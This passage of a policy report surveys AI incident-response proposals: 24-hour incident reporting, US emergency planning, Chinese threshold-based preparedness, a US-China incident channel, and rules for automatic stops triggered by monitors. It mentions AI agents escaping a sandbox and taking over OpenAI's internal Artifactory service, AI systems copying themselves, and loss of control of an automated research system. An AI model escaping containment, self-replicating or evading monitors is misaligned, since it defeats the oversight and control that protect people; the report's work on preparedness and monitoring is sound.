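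Protecting other potential victims can be very valuable in a long campaign. If somebody had recognised the first of Vapor Panda's 200 or more attacks immediately and reported it a day later, the authorities could have warned others while more than 180 attacks were still to come. But a law that applies to AI developers would probably not have led to that report, because the group relied mainly on DeepSeek, which anyone can run privately. The first warning would have had to come from a victim or a security company.

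### An incident regime with 24-hour notice

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law that would define in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document.

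For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity training intercept communications at an important facility. If the developer then found the model coaching an untrained attacker to do this at an electricity substation, the claim would be false and the developer would have to report it.

Ortega chose this definition to make decisions faster. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. Staff who discover that an attacker is using their model against a water treatment plant may not know whether disaster is plausible, especially if no water expert is on call. Comparing the event with a written claim should be easier. Ortega accepts that some cases would remain difficult, and does not specify how much evidence is enough to "weaken" a claim.

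The definition also includes near misses. In 2024 a US nuclear operator reported that a backup containment structure hadn't worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a reactor accident. Ortega wants AI developers to report similar failures before anyone is hurt.

A developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. It could call a phone line staffed around the clock, or send a short form describing the events, their effects and the developer's response so far. Ortega sees 24 hours as a compromise, because the developer needs time to understand the problem and the agency needs time to contain it. Other dangerous industries have similar limits. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and aircraft operators must report accidents immediately.

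After receiving the report, the agency could coordinate a response, for instance by helping electricity companies restore a damaged grid. It could later examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

One weakness is that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. He also doesn't say how developers should discover incidents, or who would report misuse of an open-weight model.

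The proposal covers models only after public release, so it would not have applied to the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. If a government extended it to internal use, as Ortega says it could in principle, a developer might have to claim that its sandbox contains its agents. The June takeover of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software service, would have disproved such a claim. OpenAI would have had to report the takeover by 28 June, ten days before the agents escaped again. A near-miss report could have helped prevent that escape if the agency understood the danger and had the power to demand a pause.

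### Whether a government could act on a warning

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a company automates its AI research and loses control of the resulting system. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's parameters. In the third, a company publishes a model, and users remove the safeguards that prevented it from helping with biological weapons.

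The study divides the government's task into detection, escalation and response, and finds weaknesses in all three. Under an executive order then in force, companies had to share the results of formal safety tests, but a researcher who noticed an alarming ability during ordinary development might not have had to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this part of the study describes an earlier system.

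Escalation can fail whatever the rules are. A junior official might receive a credible warning and not know whom to tell. Even if the warning reaches a senior official, that person might dismiss it because a model that speeds up AI research sounds less dangerous than one that explains how to make a toxin.

For the first emergency, Wasil and colleagues propose that within 48 hours the government halt the system's development, secure its parameters and bring together AI and security experts. That may be fast enough to stop a company's research project. It is too slow if someone has already copied the parameters, so the study focuses on prevention in the other two emergencies.

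Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview researchers at the leading companies regularly, perhaps monthly, and to place inspectors inside companies whose work affects national security. They also recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and a dedicated office to write response plans. Each plan would list what triggers it, what each agency does, and whom to call at AI and computing companies.

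These recommendations could prevent hours of confusion, but inspectors and interviews depend on someone inside the company having noticed the problem. The study's scenarios are also invented. They help find gaps in a plan but can't show how likely each emergency is or how quickly the government would respond.

### Preparing when a model reaches a threshold

In their proposal for China, Zhang and colleagues would start the response before any incident, when a model's abilities reach a level its developer has defined in advance. China's leaders have called for early warning and emergency response for AI. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what AI developers and authorities could do in each.

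In the prevention phase, a developer decides which abilities would be dangerous, what safeguards each would require and how to contact the authorities. In the monitoring phase, it tests its models regularly and looks for suspicious requests, while computing companies watch for AI systems copying themselves. If an emergency begins, the developer restricts access to the model and reports the incident. During recovery, it investigates without assigning blame, revises its safeguards and practises with simulations of past incidents. It then uses the lessons in the next round of prevention.

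The main argument for thresholds is that people can agree on them without agreeing on how close the danger is. Someone who doubts that a model will soon help novices make biological weapons can still agree on what to do if one does. Deciding this in advance also avoids a debate during the emergency, when a company may be under commercial pressure to keep its model running.

Regular ability tests can't show that an attack is under way, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as a "real-time indicator of catastrophic risk". Thresholds based on these tests help people prepare for an emergency, but they can't replace a monitor.

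Companies can also change voluntary thresholds that become inconvenient. Eight of the 20 companies that promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul have not published one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues therefore want China to make such frameworks compulsory.

### How quickly people have responded

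Past emergencies give some idea of how quickly governments can act. Ortega notes that US aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. By then, three of the four hijacked planes had hit their targets. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the authorities took 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the meltdown. In 2003 Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first SARS case, and contained the outbreak within 11 weeks.

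The aviation authorities could reach pilots directly and give one simple order, but AI companies and governments have no equivalent way to reach everyone running an open-weight model. The figures are also measured from different starting events, so they can't be used to rank the responses.

AI companies can sometimes act faster on their own systems, but OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its test runs after the alarm on 19 July. Regular drills could reveal such delays before a real attack. Wasil and colleagues recommend drills partly because FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, had identified exercises as a weak point in national preparedness.

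In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do in an imagined emergency. This can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but it can't measure how long it takes to wake an engineer or cancel a password. To measure that, a company would have to send its responders a realistic test alarm at an inconvenient hour, without warning, and time every step. The drill should include a call to an outside organisation that has agreed to play the target, because a company that practises only on its own systems won't find out if its emergency contacts are out of date.

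### The channel between the United States and China

An AI agent in one country can cause harm in another, so governments may also have to warn each other. American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

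On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but used the term "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

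In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China incident channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides still had to settle the details when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without explaining them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report explains how the incident channel would work.

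Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would allow earlier warnings but produce many more, so officials might stop treating each as urgent.

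Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Suppose an American company's agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in China, and the company reports it 24 hours after discovering what happened. The US government could not warn China until more than a day after the shutdown.

For such an attack, the channel may be most useful for preventing retaliation. Chinese officials who traced the attack to American servers might think it was deliberate, and a prompt explanation could calm them. But they would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had attacked deliberately could also claim it was an accident. Convincing them might require sharing technical records that reveal how the company's models or monitors work. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive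 information.

### When a system should stop automatically

Inside a company, software can stop an AI system within seconds, while a person may take minutes or, on a weekend, days. But if the alarm is false, an automatic stop interrupts people who have done nothing wrong.

A simple calculation shows when it is better to pause first and ask questions afterwards. Write p for the probability that the alarm is true, L for the harm that a real attack would do while people checked the alarm, and C for the cost of interrupting a harmless activity during that time. Pausing first is worthwhile if

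p × L > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier example, about one alarm in 13 was true with two independent monitors, so pausing first is worthwhile if L is more than 12 times C. If pausing a coding agent costs $10, the pause has to prevent more than $120 of harm in a real attack. If interrupting a hospital's system costs $1 million, the interruption has to prevent more than $12 million of harm. With only the first monitor, where one alarm in 11,000 was true, even the $10 pause would have to prevent about $110,000 of harm.

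The scope of the stop therefore matters as much as its speed. In the same example, about 1,000 false alarms remained after the second monitor. If each alarm paused one conversation, about 1,000 people would have a short wait, whereas switching off the model for everyone each time would take the service down about 1,000 times, including for hospitals and emergency services that relied on it.

A person can consider information that the monitor lacks, such as whether a customer has hired the agent to test the customer's own defences. An abrupt stop can also cause damage, for instance if an agent is halfway through moving a database. And if attackers know what triggers a shutdown, they can cause one to disrupt a service or make its operator disable the safeguard.

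But human confirmation can fail too, as it did at OpenAI in June. A company can reduce both risks by deciding in advance which steps software may take alone. One possible arrangement follows.

| Step | Who is affected by a false alarm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the agent's next action | One user | Software |
| Cut the agent's outside connections | One user and the services the agent is using | Software, unless a sudden stop would be dangerous |
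| Cancel a password or key | Everyone who shares it | A responder, or software if nobody answers in time |
| Switch off a model for all customers | Every customer | A senior responder, with a backup ready for essential services |

The third step uses a time limit, like the 30-minute one OpenAI is developing, but half an hour is too long for an attack that takes four minutes. Immediately holding the agent's next action would stop the attack while a person decides, unless the agent can continue through another account or a program it has already started.

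Nuclear plants combine automatic protection with human review. As Ortega notes, US operators must report events that activate a reactor's protection system, whether a person or the system triggered it. AI companies could similarly review every automatic stop to learn which alarms were false and correct the rules.

Software could also automatically warn the target's security team. If one warning in 13 were true, the team would have to check 12 false ones for each real attack, but nobody would lose service during the checks.
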